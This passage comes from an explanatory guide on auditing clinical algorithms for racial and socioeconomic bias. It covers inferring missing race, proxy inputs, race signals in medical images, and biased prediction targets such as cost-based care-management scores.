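Kallus and colleagues tested the method on 4,891 White, Black and Asian patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies greatly between people. They hid the patients' race and tried to compare how often a dosing algorithm correctly recommended a high dose in each group. Using genetic variants related to both race and dose, they showed that the algorithm did this less often for Asian patients than for others. They could not tell whether it worked better for White or Black patients, even after adding data on current medications. In their mortgage data, where they used only county and income, the bounds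 were wide enough to include a gap of zero.

### When race arrives late

Some missing entries are filled in later, so the date of an audit can change its result. Gosciak and colleagues studied 5.3 million US primary care patients whose race or ethnicity eventually reached a national registry. For 73% of them, it arrived late, and for more than half, the delay was at least 60 days. These delays run until the registry received the information, and the patient may have given it earlier.

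The researchers then recalculated the rates of six diagnoses, tests and procedures for the first quarter of 2018 as if they had done the analysis at different times. Immediately after the quarter, they would have known the race of only 59% of 1.8 million patients. Patients whose race was recorded later tended to be older and less healthy, so the early results usually underestimated the rates. For example, the early figure for diabetes blood tests among Hispanic patients was 5.6 percentage points too low.

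Nationally, gaps between groups changed less, because the errors often went in the same direction for every group. The average error in a gap ranged from 0.6 points for diabetes to 2.1 points for electrocardiograms. Local results were less reliable. In Arkansas, early data showed almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian or Pacific Islander patients, but the complete data showed a gap of more than 5 points. At individual practices, 13% of the estimated rates were off by more than 10 points.

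Weighting with BIFSG probabilities improved the average estimates of all six rates but significantly improved estimates of the gaps for only three. Gosciak and colleagues studied health outcomes, so the effect on an algorithm's sensitivity could be larger or smaller. An auditor can measure it by saving the original predictions and outcomes and repeating the comparison as more race entries arrive.

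### Whether auditors should infer race

Patients give a hospital their name and address for treatment and billing, and few would expect it to use these details to estimate their race. When patients have declined to state their race, inferring it also overrides their decision.

The method relies on stereotypes about names and places. It assigns a low probability of being Black to a Black patient who has a common surname and lives in a mostly White neighbourhood. The result for Black patients therefore depends most on patients in segregated neighbourhoods, whose care may differ from that of patients elsewhere. Gosciak and colleagues warn that imputing race can also entrench racial categories.

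Inferred data can be misused. If a hospital stores the probabilities in patients' charts, staff or software could later use them to decide who receives a service. The danger may be greater in other settings. Chasalow and colleagues tested their method by inferring the religious sect of voters in Lebanon, where similar data could help someone target a minority.

The law also limits how organisations can use inferred race. Chen and colleagues explain that US regulators have used BISG to look for lending discrimination, including in one case that led to a $98 million penalty, but that lenders may not use the results to make decisions. In the EU, inferred ethnicity can count as special-category data, so a developer may need the permission in Article 10(5) of the AI Act to use it.

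The main argument for inferring race is that disparities may otherwise go undetected. This is persuasive when an algorithm could cause serious harm and collecting the data would take years, but much weaker when a hospital could survey a sample of patients within a few months. *IDEAL*, a project to improve race and ethnicity data, similarly holds that inference can reveal groups that the records cover poorly but is not an appropriate replacement for self-reported data.

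Inferring a missing attribute is easier to defend for groups than for individuals because errors can cancel out in a total. If 1,000 patients each have an 80% probability of being Black, and the probabilities are accurate, about 800 of them are Black. But labelling all 1,000 as Black would be wrong for about 200.

An auditor can reasonably use the probabilities to estimate a range for a gap between groups, to check whether patients with a race entry resemble those without one, or to decide which clinics most need better records. A hospital should not use them to fill in a patient's race, supply an input to a race-aware model or choose anyone's treatment. The auditor should keep the probabilities outside the medical record, restrict access to them, delete them after the audit and leave out patients who declined to give their race.

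Inferring a missing attribute is least useful for some of the groups that records already cover badly. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study in which existing datasets, some of which used imputation, misclassified more than 80% of people who described themselves as American Indian or Alaska Native. To measure how well an algorithm works for these patients, an auditor will usually have to ask patients how they identify, ideally with the help of tribal health organisations.

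## Finding inputs that reveal an attribute the model was never given

Race can still influence the predictions of a model that never receives it, through proxy inputs such as:

- postcode, because many cities are segregated;
- insurance, which depends on income and employment;
- preferred language, which often follows national origin;
- the number of previous visits, which reflects access to care as well as illness;
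- test ordering, because a missing result may indicate which hospital or doctor the patient saw;
- the wording of notes, which can reveal the writer's specialty or attitude to the patient.

### How weak clues combine

In this invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, and a model receives six yes-or-no clues about each patient, one of each kind. One clue is whether the patient has public insurance, and another is whether the notes say the patient "claims" to have a symptom. Each clue is present for 65% of group B and 35% of group A, so anyone who guessed a patient's group from a single clue would be right 65% of the time. The table shows what all six reveal together, assuming the clues are unrelated to each other within each group.

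| Clues present | Patients in group A | Patients in group B | Chance that the patient is in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 319 | 22 | 7% |
| 2 | 328 | 95 | 22% |
| 3 | 235 | 235 | 50% |
| 4 | 95 | 328 | 78% |
| 5 or 6 | 22 | 319 | 93% |

The AUC for predicting a patient's group rises from 0.65 with one clue to 0.85 with six.

Now suppose that 20% of group B and 10% of group A have the outcome, and that the clues are linked to the outcome only through group membership. A model trained on one clue would predict average risks for the two groups that differ by less than 1 percentage point. With six clues, the averages would be 16.9% for group B and 13.1% for group A. The model would recreate almost two fifths of the difference between the groups without ever receiving group membership.

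Six real clues would usually reveal less than this, because real clues overlap (neighbours often have similar insurance, for example). But many models have hundreds of inputs.

### Predicting race and insurance from images

Medical images can contain information about a patient's race even though they have no race field to delete. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from scans. The AUC was 0.97 to 0.99 on three large collections of chest X-rays, and 0.91 to 0.98 when they tested each model on a collection it was not trained on. For chest CT scans, the AUC was 0.96, falling to 0.87 to 0.90 on scans from elsewhere. For mammograms, it was 0.81.

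The researchers then tested several possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | AUC for predicting race |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Use body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Disease | Use the diagnostic labels alone | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Breast density and age | Use these two alone | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body size together | Use these without the image | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Bone density | Use X-rays with the brightest areas, such as bone, toned down | 0.95 to 0.96 for Black patients |

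The first four explanations fail because those characteristics predict race much less well than the images do. The fifth fails because models can still predict race when most of the bone density information is removed. Models could also predict race from X-rays so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

One model, trained on data in which diseases were equally distributed, had a much lower AUC of 0.75, so disease may contribute more than the labels alone suggest. The study also left out Hispanic and Native American patients.

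Gichoya and colleagues relied on the general view that radiologists cannot recognise race from these images. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* later tested this with three experienced radiologists and 480 chest X-rays, and found that a model identified patients' demographic attributes better than the radiologists did.

The finding is weaker for some kinds of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos, but predicted race less well and did worse at another institution. Its experiments suggest that the models relied on other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

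Images can also carry information about insurance. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025) trained models to distinguish private insurance from Medicaid or Medicare, using X-rays labelled as normal from patients under 65. The best model had an AUC of 0.70 on 36,255 images from Boston and 0.68 on 6,261 from Stanford. When the researchers assigned the insurance labels at random, the AUC fell to about 0.5, which is chance level.

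Race does not explain most of the model's ability to predict insurance. In the Boston training data, 44% of White patients and 27% of Black patients had private insurance, but age, race and sex together predicted insurance with an AUC of only 0.59. A model trained only on White patients still reached an AUC of 0.70 in Boston and 0.65 at Stanford.

The source of the signal is unknown. Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues suggest differences in equipment, or physical effects of stress, nutrition and access to care. Long-term illness is another possibility. Most people under 65 with Medicare qualify through disability, and their illness may leave traces on X-rays labeled "normal". An AUC of 0.70 is too low to identify an individual's insurance reliably, though the signal could still shift average predictions.

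### Information that is present, used or harmful

These studies show that images contain information about sensitive attributes. An auditor also needs to answer the questions below, each of which requires its own test.

| Question | Test | Why a "yes" does not settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Do the inputs predict the attribute? | Train a separate model to predict it, and check the result on new patients | The clinical algorithm may ignore the information |
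| Does the clinical algorithm use the information? | Remove or shuffle the suspect inputs and see whether predictions change | Using it may make predictions more accurate for everyone |
| Does that use harm anyone? | Compare patients alike in clinical need, with and without the suspect inputs | The auditor still has to find a remedy that does not make care worse |

Researchers have sometimes treated the first test as an answer to the second question. In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the Gichoya study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) took a model trained to detect disease, replaced its final layer, and trained only the new layer to predict race. The AUC was 0.86 for Black patients. They concluded that such models are likely to use cues related to race in their decisions.

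Glocker and colleagues explain why this does not follow. A neural network first turns an image into a set of numbers called features, and its final layer then weights and adds them to make a prediction. Suppose there are two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, that vary independently and by the same amount:

disease score = *x*₁ + *x*₂

race score = *x*₁ − *x*₂

The features contain everything needed to calculate both scores, but the scores are uncorrelated. A model could therefore have features that predict race perfectly and still not use race when it predicts disease. Glocker and colleagues compare checking whether features predict race to a diagnostic test with 100% sensitivity and an unknown false positive rate. If the features cannot predict race, the auditor can rule out that the model uses it, but a positive result is not enough to show that it does.

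In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured all three things on the same foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Using 230,697 chest X-rays from 60,518 patients, they tested how well each model's features predicted a patient characteristic. They then subtracted the part of the features that predicted it and measured how much this lowered the AUC for detecting ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs.

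| Characteristic | AUC for predicting it from the features | Average fall in AUC for the findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was harder to predict than sex or race, but removing it had the largest effect, probably because it causes changes on the X-ray that overlap with the findings.

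Removing race also did not close the racial gap in performance. For a typical finding, the AUC differed by about 0.07 between the racial groups with the best and worst results, and this difference barely changed after removal. Part of it may be chance, because average AUCs across all the findings ranged only from 0.75 to 0.77. Still, the experiment shows that a model can perform unevenly even when it makes little use of race, so a "no" to the second question does not rule out harm either.

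The method removed only linear information, meaning what a weighted sum of the features could reveal. A more flexible model could still predict race from what was left, with an AUC of 0.91, and a clinical algorithm with a more complex final stage might use that information. The patients also came from one hospital, and the team did not establish whether the result holds after developers adapt a model to a specific task.

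*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* describes another way to test whether a model's use of an attribute causes harm. Researchers train several versions of the model, varying how strongly its features predict the attribute, and check whether the gap between groups changes too. If it does, the model is probably relying on the attribute in a way that affects fairness. The test requires retraining the model, so a hospital would usually need the developer's help.

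### Shuffling inputs and comparing similar patients

Suppose the developer of the invented sepsis alert adds the number of hospital visits in the past year as an input. The alert might then treat uninsured patients, who tend to have fewer visits, as healthier than they are. The auditor selects 200 insured and 200 uninsured patients who developed sepsis and had similar vital signs and blood test results on arrival.

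The auditor first runs the alert unchanged, then randomly shuffles the visit counts among all patients, so that the counts no longer carry any information, and runs it again. Finally, the developer retrains the alert without visit counts.

| Invented example | Insured patients flagged | Uninsured patients flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert unchanged | 160 of 200 (80%) | 130 of 200 (65%) | 15 points |
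| Visit counts shuffled | 156 of 200 (78%) | 150 of 200 (75%) | 3 points |
| Retrained without visit counts | 158 of 200 (79%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 9 points |

Shuffling the visit counts removes most of the gap, so the alert's use of them makes it miss more uninsured patients. Retraining without them helps less because the new version gives more weight to other inputs that carry similar information, such as the number of old blood tests on file. An auditor who only checked that the developer had deleted the visit counts would overlook these other inputs.

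Shuffling can also mislead. If two inputs carry the same information, shuffling one may change little because the alert still has the other, so the auditor should shuffle related inputs together. Shuffling can create impossible patients, such as someone with 12 recent visits and no medical history, for whom the predictions mean little. Swapping values only between patients of similar age and health reduces this problem.

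The comparison requires a measure of clinical need that the proxy does not distort. Vital signs on arrival are suitable here, but the cost of past care would not be, because it also depends on access to care. Gao and colleagues describe a related standard, conditional statistical parity, under which an algorithm should flag the same share of each group among patients who are alike in other relevant ways.

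Without such a comparison, an auditor cannot tell what caused a gap between groups. *CheXclusion* (2020), an early study of chest X-ray models, found that patients with Medicaid had the worst results of any insurance group in one dataset. This is evidence of a disparity, but not that the models inferred patients' insurance type and used it, because the patients' illnesses or the quality of their images could also have differed.

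Glocker and colleagues looked for the cause of racial gaps by swapping training data. They tested a model trained on one hospital's X-rays on X-rays from another hospital with a different mix of patients, and vice versa. The gaps in each test set were much the same with either model. This suggests that the gaps came at least partly from differences between the patients in the test data, not only from an association between race and disease that one model had learned.

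### A tool for auditing the training data

An auditor can look for suspect inputs before anyone builds a model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA. G-AUDIT extends *Data AUDIT* (2023), a method for medical images, to text and tables.

*New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, an August 2026 news report in The Jerusalem Post, gives the example of a dataset that combines skin images from a cancer clinic and a general clinic. The clinics use different cameras, and the cancer clinic's images often include a ruler. A model trained on this dataset can learn to associate the ruler and the camera with cancer, and then fail on a smartphone photograph.

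G-AUDIT gives each attribute two scores. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label, such as whether a skin growth is malignant:

utility = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *A*)

Here *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label *Y*, and *H*(*Y* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains after learning the attribute *A*. In an invented dataset, half of the images show cancer, so the uncertainty is 1 bit, as for a coin toss. The cancer clinic and the general clinic each supplied half of the images, and cancer appears in 80% of the cancer clinic's images and 20% of the general clinic's. Knowing the clinic reduces the uncertainty to 0.72 bits, so the clinic's utility is 0.28 bits before the tool's adjustment for chance.

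Detectability measures how well a model can predict the attribute from the inputs. When the disease affects what the input looks like, as in a skin image, the tool trains a separate model for each diagnosis. With a single model, signs of cancer could help predict the clinic and make it seem more detectable than it is. An attribute that scores highly on both measures is a potential shortcut, because a model can detect it and using it would improve the model's performance during training.

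Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to a public dataset of 25,331 skin images. The table shows some of the results.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.86 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.89 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.11 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.17 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.42 |

Image height has no medical meaning, but it can indicate the camera or the clinic. It remained detectable even after the researchers resized every image to the same dimensions. Skin colour was fairly detectable but was unrelated to the diagnosis in this dataset. A model is therefore unlikely to use it as a shortcut here, but may still not work equally well on dark and light skin.

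The team also analysed short extracts from clinical notes labelled for stigmatising language. In two of the three tasks, the clinical specialty revealed more about the label than race or sex did. But specialty can be a proxy input, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. In a third dataset, on deaths in intensive care, many of the most detectable attributes were the absence of a value, such as an unrecorded temperature.

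To estimate how much damage a shortcut could do, the researchers added an artificial marker to the data, linked it to the label, and then reversed the link in the test data. When the marker had about the same utility as the strongest real attributes in the skin images, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since a real association is unlikely to reverse completely.

G-AUDIT can assess only recorded attributes. It examines a dataset rather than a model, so its scores cannot show whether a particular model uses an attribute or harms anyone. Drenkow and colleagues add that experts must decide whether an attribute with high scores is a shortcut or a legitimate medical sign.

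### When removing an input makes care worse

Many proxy inputs are also medically useful. A postcode may reflect air pollution as well as race, and frequent hospital visits can be a sign of serious illness. If the developer of the sepsis alert removes the visit counts, the alert may miss fewer uninsured patients but raise more false alarms.

Removing race itself can have a similar effect. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, studied 4,230 patients in Southern California who had already had surgery for bowel cancer. They built models to predict whether the cancer would return within three years, which could help doctors decide how closely to monitor each patient. The table compares a model that left out race and ethnicity with one that included them. A patient counts as flagged if their predicted risk is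 5% or more.

| Group | Recurrences missed, without race | Recurrences missed, with race | False positive rate, without race | False positive rate, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |
| Largest gap between groups | 8.9 points | 7.6 points | 5.6 points | 17.8 points |

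Leaving out race widened the largest gap in missed recurrences and worsened calibration for Black patients. Their calibration slope, which should be 1, was 1.51 without race and 1.09 with it. A slope above 1 means the predictions are too close together, so the model underestimated risk for the Black patients most likely to have a recurrence.

But leaving out race also made false positive rates much more equal. Khor and colleagues prioritized missed recurrences because they considered these far more harmful than unnecessary tests. The evidence for a wider gap in missed recurrences is weak, since the confidence intervals for the two models overlap almost completely. Among Hispanic patients, the difference between 12.0% and 9.2% is only about three people.

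Khor and colleagues also calculated net benefit, which weighs detected recurrences against false alarms. It was slightly higher for White and Black patients when the model omitted race, and slightly higher for the other two groups when the model included it. For Hispanic patients, flagging everyone would have had a higher net benefit than using either model. The study therefore shows that deleting race can do harm, but not that including it is better for every group.

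*Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, a study of a model that guides breast screening, found a similar trade-off. Without race and ethnicity, the model overestimated risk in some groups and underestimated it in others. The version that included them identified more of the Black and Hispanic women who would develop advanced cancer, but fewer of the Asian and White women who would.

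An auditor who finds a harmful proxy input should ask the developer to build versions of the model with and without it, then compare sensitivity, false positive rates and calibration in each group. Replacing the input with a more direct measure, such as using air pollution readings instead of a postcode, may work better than deleting it. For the sepsis alert, the developer could add how long the hospital has held records for each patient, which would help distinguish people who have been healthy from those whose illnesses nobody recorded.

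## Checking whether the predicted outcome is a fair measure of need

Even an auditor who checks every input can miss a disparity that comes from the outcome a model predicts. Developers often choose a proxy outcome, such as a recorded diagnosis or the cost of care, because data on need are scarce. If the proxy undercounts need more in one group than in another, a model that predicts the proxy accurately for both groups can still disadvantage the first group.

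In this invented example, a model predicts which patients have a diagnosis of diabetes. Doctors have diagnosed 80% of the people with diabetes in group A but only 50% in group B. If the model is perfectly calibrated to diagnoses, doctors diagnose nobody by mistake, and these shares are the same at every level of risk, then:

true risk = predicted risk / share of cases that doctors diagnose

A predicted risk of 8% therefore means a true risk of 10% in group A and 16% in group B. An auditor who compared the predictions with the diagnoses would find no error in either group.

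*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) distinguishes this problem, in which the proxy measures the right thing unevenly, from using a proxy that measures something else, such as cost instead of need. A developer can fix a poorly chosen outcome by predicting a different one, but uneven recording calls for better measurement.

### The algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for care-management programmes, which offer people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The paper did not name the product, but KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) identified it as Optum's.

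The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, along with age and sex but not race. It predicted each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

| Patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
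|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm was well calibrated for cost, but at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. These measurements matter because a count of conditions depends partly on diagnoses, which may be incomplete.

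Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, on average, than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other possible causes, including poor transport, the demands of work and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check because it is easy to measure and reliable.

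To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses that the patients turned out to have, which can't be known in advance, so it doesn't show what a better algorithm would achieve.

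### What changing the target did

For a more realistic test, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same data, again without race, and changed only the target. The table describes the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores.

| Target | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
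| Avoidable cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost almost doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. It also selected patients who accounted for less of the spending, so a hospital has to decide whether the programme is meant mainly to save money or to help the sickest patients.

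Doctors' judgement corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a clinician's review will correct for a poor prediction target.

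The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The inputs stayed the same, so in this case proxy inputs were not the main problem.

Obermeyer and others later described their wider experience in the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes. They had found algorithms that predicted the wrong outcome far more often than algorithms that predicted the right outcome but did so poorly for underserved groups. The hospital data are now more than ten years old, so an auditor should check what a current care-management tool predicts rather than assume it still predicts cost.

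### Diagnoses, visits, decisions and missed appointments

Other common targets can mismeasure need in their own ways.

| Proxy outcome | What it may stand for | Whose need it can misrepresent |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded diagnosis | Disease | People whom doctors test or diagnose less often |
| Clinic or hospital visit | Need for care | People who have trouble getting an appointment or reaching the clinic |
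| Clinician's past decision | Severity of illness | People whose symptoms clinicians took less seriously |
| Missed appointment | Unwillingness to attend | People who wanted to attend but could not |

*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that predicts whether a doctor has diagnosed a patient with diabetes. The model underestimates the true risk of diabetes in every group, most severely for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

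Diagnoses are sometimes missing in groups an auditor would not expect. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) compared blood test results with health records for 186,449 people in UK Biobank. This research project tested every participant's blood when they joined, whether or not a doctor would have ordered the test. The researchers also trained models to choose which 10% of people without a record of the condition being studied to test.

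| Condition suggested by the blood test | No record of it on joining | Of these, recorded within five years | Cases missed by training on records instead of blood tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 19% | 81% | 26% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 32% | 55% | 23% |
| Anaemia | 62% | 31% | 29% |

The last column shows how many fewer cases a model found when it learned from records. One abnormal blood test is not a diagnosis, and doctors may have judged some mild results unimportant.

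For anaemia, White and better-off participants had more missing diagnoses. Among people with no recorded diagnosis when they joined the study, the share who had one recorded within five years was 14 percentage points higher in non-White than in White participants, and 11 points higher in the most deprived fifth than in the least deprived. The severity of the anaemia did not explain these differences.

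For diabetes, training the model on blood tests raised the share of unrecorded cases it found among non-White participants from 32% to 89% and did not change the share among White participants. But the model found these extra cases by selecting 74% of non-White participants for testing, up from 26%, and only about 3% of those selected had a result in the diabetic range. The blood test may also give higher readings in South Asian and Black people than in others with the same blood sugar, so it may not be equally accurate in every group even if it reflects the disease more closely than a diagnosis does.

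*Advancing health equity in proactive health management* notes that vulnerable groups have fewer medical visits even when their health risks are the same or greater. In the data from Obermeyer and colleagues, Black patients had more chronic conditions on average than White patients and fewer outpatient visits (4.3 compared with 4.9 per year), but almost twice as many emergency visits. A model that predicts outpatient visits could therefore understate their need, while one that predicts emergency visits might not.

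A model trained to copy clinicians' past decisions will also copy any differences in how they treat patients. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (Sadhuka, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied 425,087 visits to a Boston emergency department. Nurses rated women's cases as less urgent than those of men with the same estimated risk of death, but the difference was only 0.03 on a five-point scale, too small to matter much by itself.

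A clinic might predict which patients will miss appointments so that it can double-book their slots. Even if the predictions are accurate, double-booking would mean longer waits for people who missed earlier appointments because a bus was late or an employer refused time off. If the clinic wants to improve attendance, it needs to predict who would come if offered a reminder or a lift.

### Outcomes that appear only after a test or an admission

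Some outcomes are known only for patients whom clinicians chose to test or admit. In an invented example, groups A and B each have 100 patients with heart disease, including 50 with obvious signs. Doctors test everyone with obvious signs, as well as 30 of the other 50 patients in group A but none of the other 50 in group B. The algorithm flags 90% of patients with obvious signs and 30% of the rest.

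| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients tested | 80 | 50 |
| Tested and flagged | 54 (68%) | 45 (90%) |
| All ill patients | 100 | 100 |
| All ill patients flagged | 60 (60%) | 60 (60%) |

The algorithm works equally well for both groups, but doctors are failing to test half of the ill patients in group B. An auditor with data only on tested patients would wrongly conclude that the algorithm works much better for group B.

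Sadhuka and colleagues built a statistical model for data that recorded deaths in hospital but not deaths among patients sent home from the emergency department. The model assumes that clinicians use recorded information, such as blood pressure, and signs missing from the record, such as slurred speech, to estimate each patient's risk of dying. In the model, they admit the patient to a ward if the risk passes one threshold, and to intensive care if it passes a higher one. If clinicians apply a high threshold to a group, they admit fewer of its patients than the patients' risk would suggest, and a larger share of those admitted die.

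| Group | Admitted to hospital | Threshold for hospital | Threshold for intensive care (95% interval) | Deaths in intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 39.4% | 0.8% | 6.4% (5.5 to 7.3) | 14.6% |
| White | 53.6% | 0.3% | 4.7% (4.5 to 4.9) | 12.1% |
| Black | 39.5% | 0.3% | 3.9% (3.6 to 4.2) | 9.7% |
| Hispanic | 36.3% | 0.4% | 3.7% (3.1 to 4.3) | 8.4% |

By these estimates, Asian patients had to be at greater risk than others before clinicians admitted them. The intensive care threshold was also higher for women (5.1%) than for men (4.5%). An algorithm trained on deaths in hospital would therefore learn from patients admitted at different levels of risk in each group.

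The thresholds do not prove discrimination. Sadhuka and colleagues warn that their model cannot explain the differences between men and women, which could reflect other illnesses or how full the hospital was. The same caution applies to race. The data also lacked the ages of patients who were not admitted, so age differences could affect the hospital thresholds.

Selective testing can reverse a model's ranking of patients. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, whether a patient would need a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. They trained the models only on patients who had undergone cardiac catheterization, an invasive test. Among such patients, the AUC was 0.74 to 0.77. Among untested patients, the AUC for predicting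 a major cardiac event within 30 days was 0.38 to 0.48, worse than chance.

The study's explanation is that doctors send a patient with a normal ECG for catheterization only if something else worries them, such as severe symptoms or a blood test result. A normal ECG can therefore be a sign of disease among tested patients, even though it usually means lower risk among untested patients. The two AUCs measure different outcomes, so the size of the fall is uncertain. However, models trained on types of heart attack that are visible on an ECG reached AUCs of 0.68 to 0.71 in the same untested patients. The study did not compare racial groups, but if doctors test one group less often, the ranking may fail for more of its patients.

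### A test for a biased outcome

An auditor can test the target in four steps:

1. Name the outcome that matters for the decision, without looking at which data are available.
2. Find a second measure that is closer to it, such as blood tests done on everyone, death records or patients' own reports of symptoms.
3. Compare groups at equal scores, first on the model's target and then on the second measure.
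4. If the second measure differs between groups, ask the developer to train the model on another target and repeat the comparison.

Suppose the developer of the invented sepsis alert trained it to predict a recorded diagnosis of sepsis. The hospital wants to find patients who need early treatment, so the auditor measures need by organ failure within three days, based on blood tests that every inpatient has. The table compares patients who scored between 10% and 15%.

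| Invented example | Prefer English | Prefer another language |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,000 | 400 |
| Recorded diagnosis of sepsis | 240 (12%) | 48 (12%) |
| Organ failure within three days | 300 (15%) | 84 (21%) |

The alert predicts diagnoses equally well for both groups, but at the same scores, organ failure is 6 percentage points more common in patients who prefer another language (95% confidence interval about 2 to 10). Doctors may be missing sepsis in these patients, or their organ failure may more often have another cause, so the auditor should ask clinicians to review a sample of records from both groups. If diagnoses had also been more common in these patients at the same scores, the auditor would also have needed to look for a problem in the inputs or the model.

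A small sample may be enough to compare possible targets before training a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested the AEquity method on total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions, using 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data. The auditor still has to justify the new target on clinical grounds, because selecting a larger share of Black patients is evidence of a fairer target only if those patients have greater need.

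### When no better measure exists

The hospital may get a better measure by testing a random sample of patients, including those with low scores whom doctors would not normally test. If the test is invasive, it is safer to follow untested patients and see who becomes seriously ill, although this will miss milder cases.

An auditor who doesn't know how well the proxy measures the true outcome can calculate how much the predictions depend on it. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) propose modelling the true outcome together with the way the proxy measures it. This can improve predictions if there is good information about the measurement process. If there isn't, the analyst can vary the assumptions and see how much the predictions change. For example, if doctors diagnose between 60% and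 90% of cases in a group, a predicted 6% risk of being diagnosed corresponds to a risk of between 6.7% and 10% of having the disease. If the hospital offers treatment at a risk of 8%, that range is too wide to show whether the patient should receive it.

Removing some inputs may also help. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* cites a model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury predicted stroke. These factors have little to do with stroke, but they identify people who use a lot of healthcare. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) returned to the care-management case. They trained simple and complex models to predict cost, then tested how well each identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. They concluded that leaving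 out inputs can improve both accuracy and equity when only a proxy is available.

The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* states that a model with a biased target will be biased whatever its inputs. Removing an input can still reduce the bias without eliminating it. Until the hospital has a better measure of need, it can offer help to patients with high scores, but it should not refuse help because a score is low. It should also let clinicians and patients request the service directly.

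## When race is used in place of a biological or social measure

Developers deliberately added race to many clinical formulas, whereas some other inputs reveal it by accident. They had usually found that average results differed between racial groups but had not measured the cause in each patient, so they adjusted every Black patient's result by the same amount.

An auditor who finds race among the inputs should ask what it stands for and whether staff could measure that instead.

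| Tool | What race stood in for | More direct measure |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function equation | How much creatinine the body makes, mostly in muscle | Cystatin C, or a measured filtration rate |
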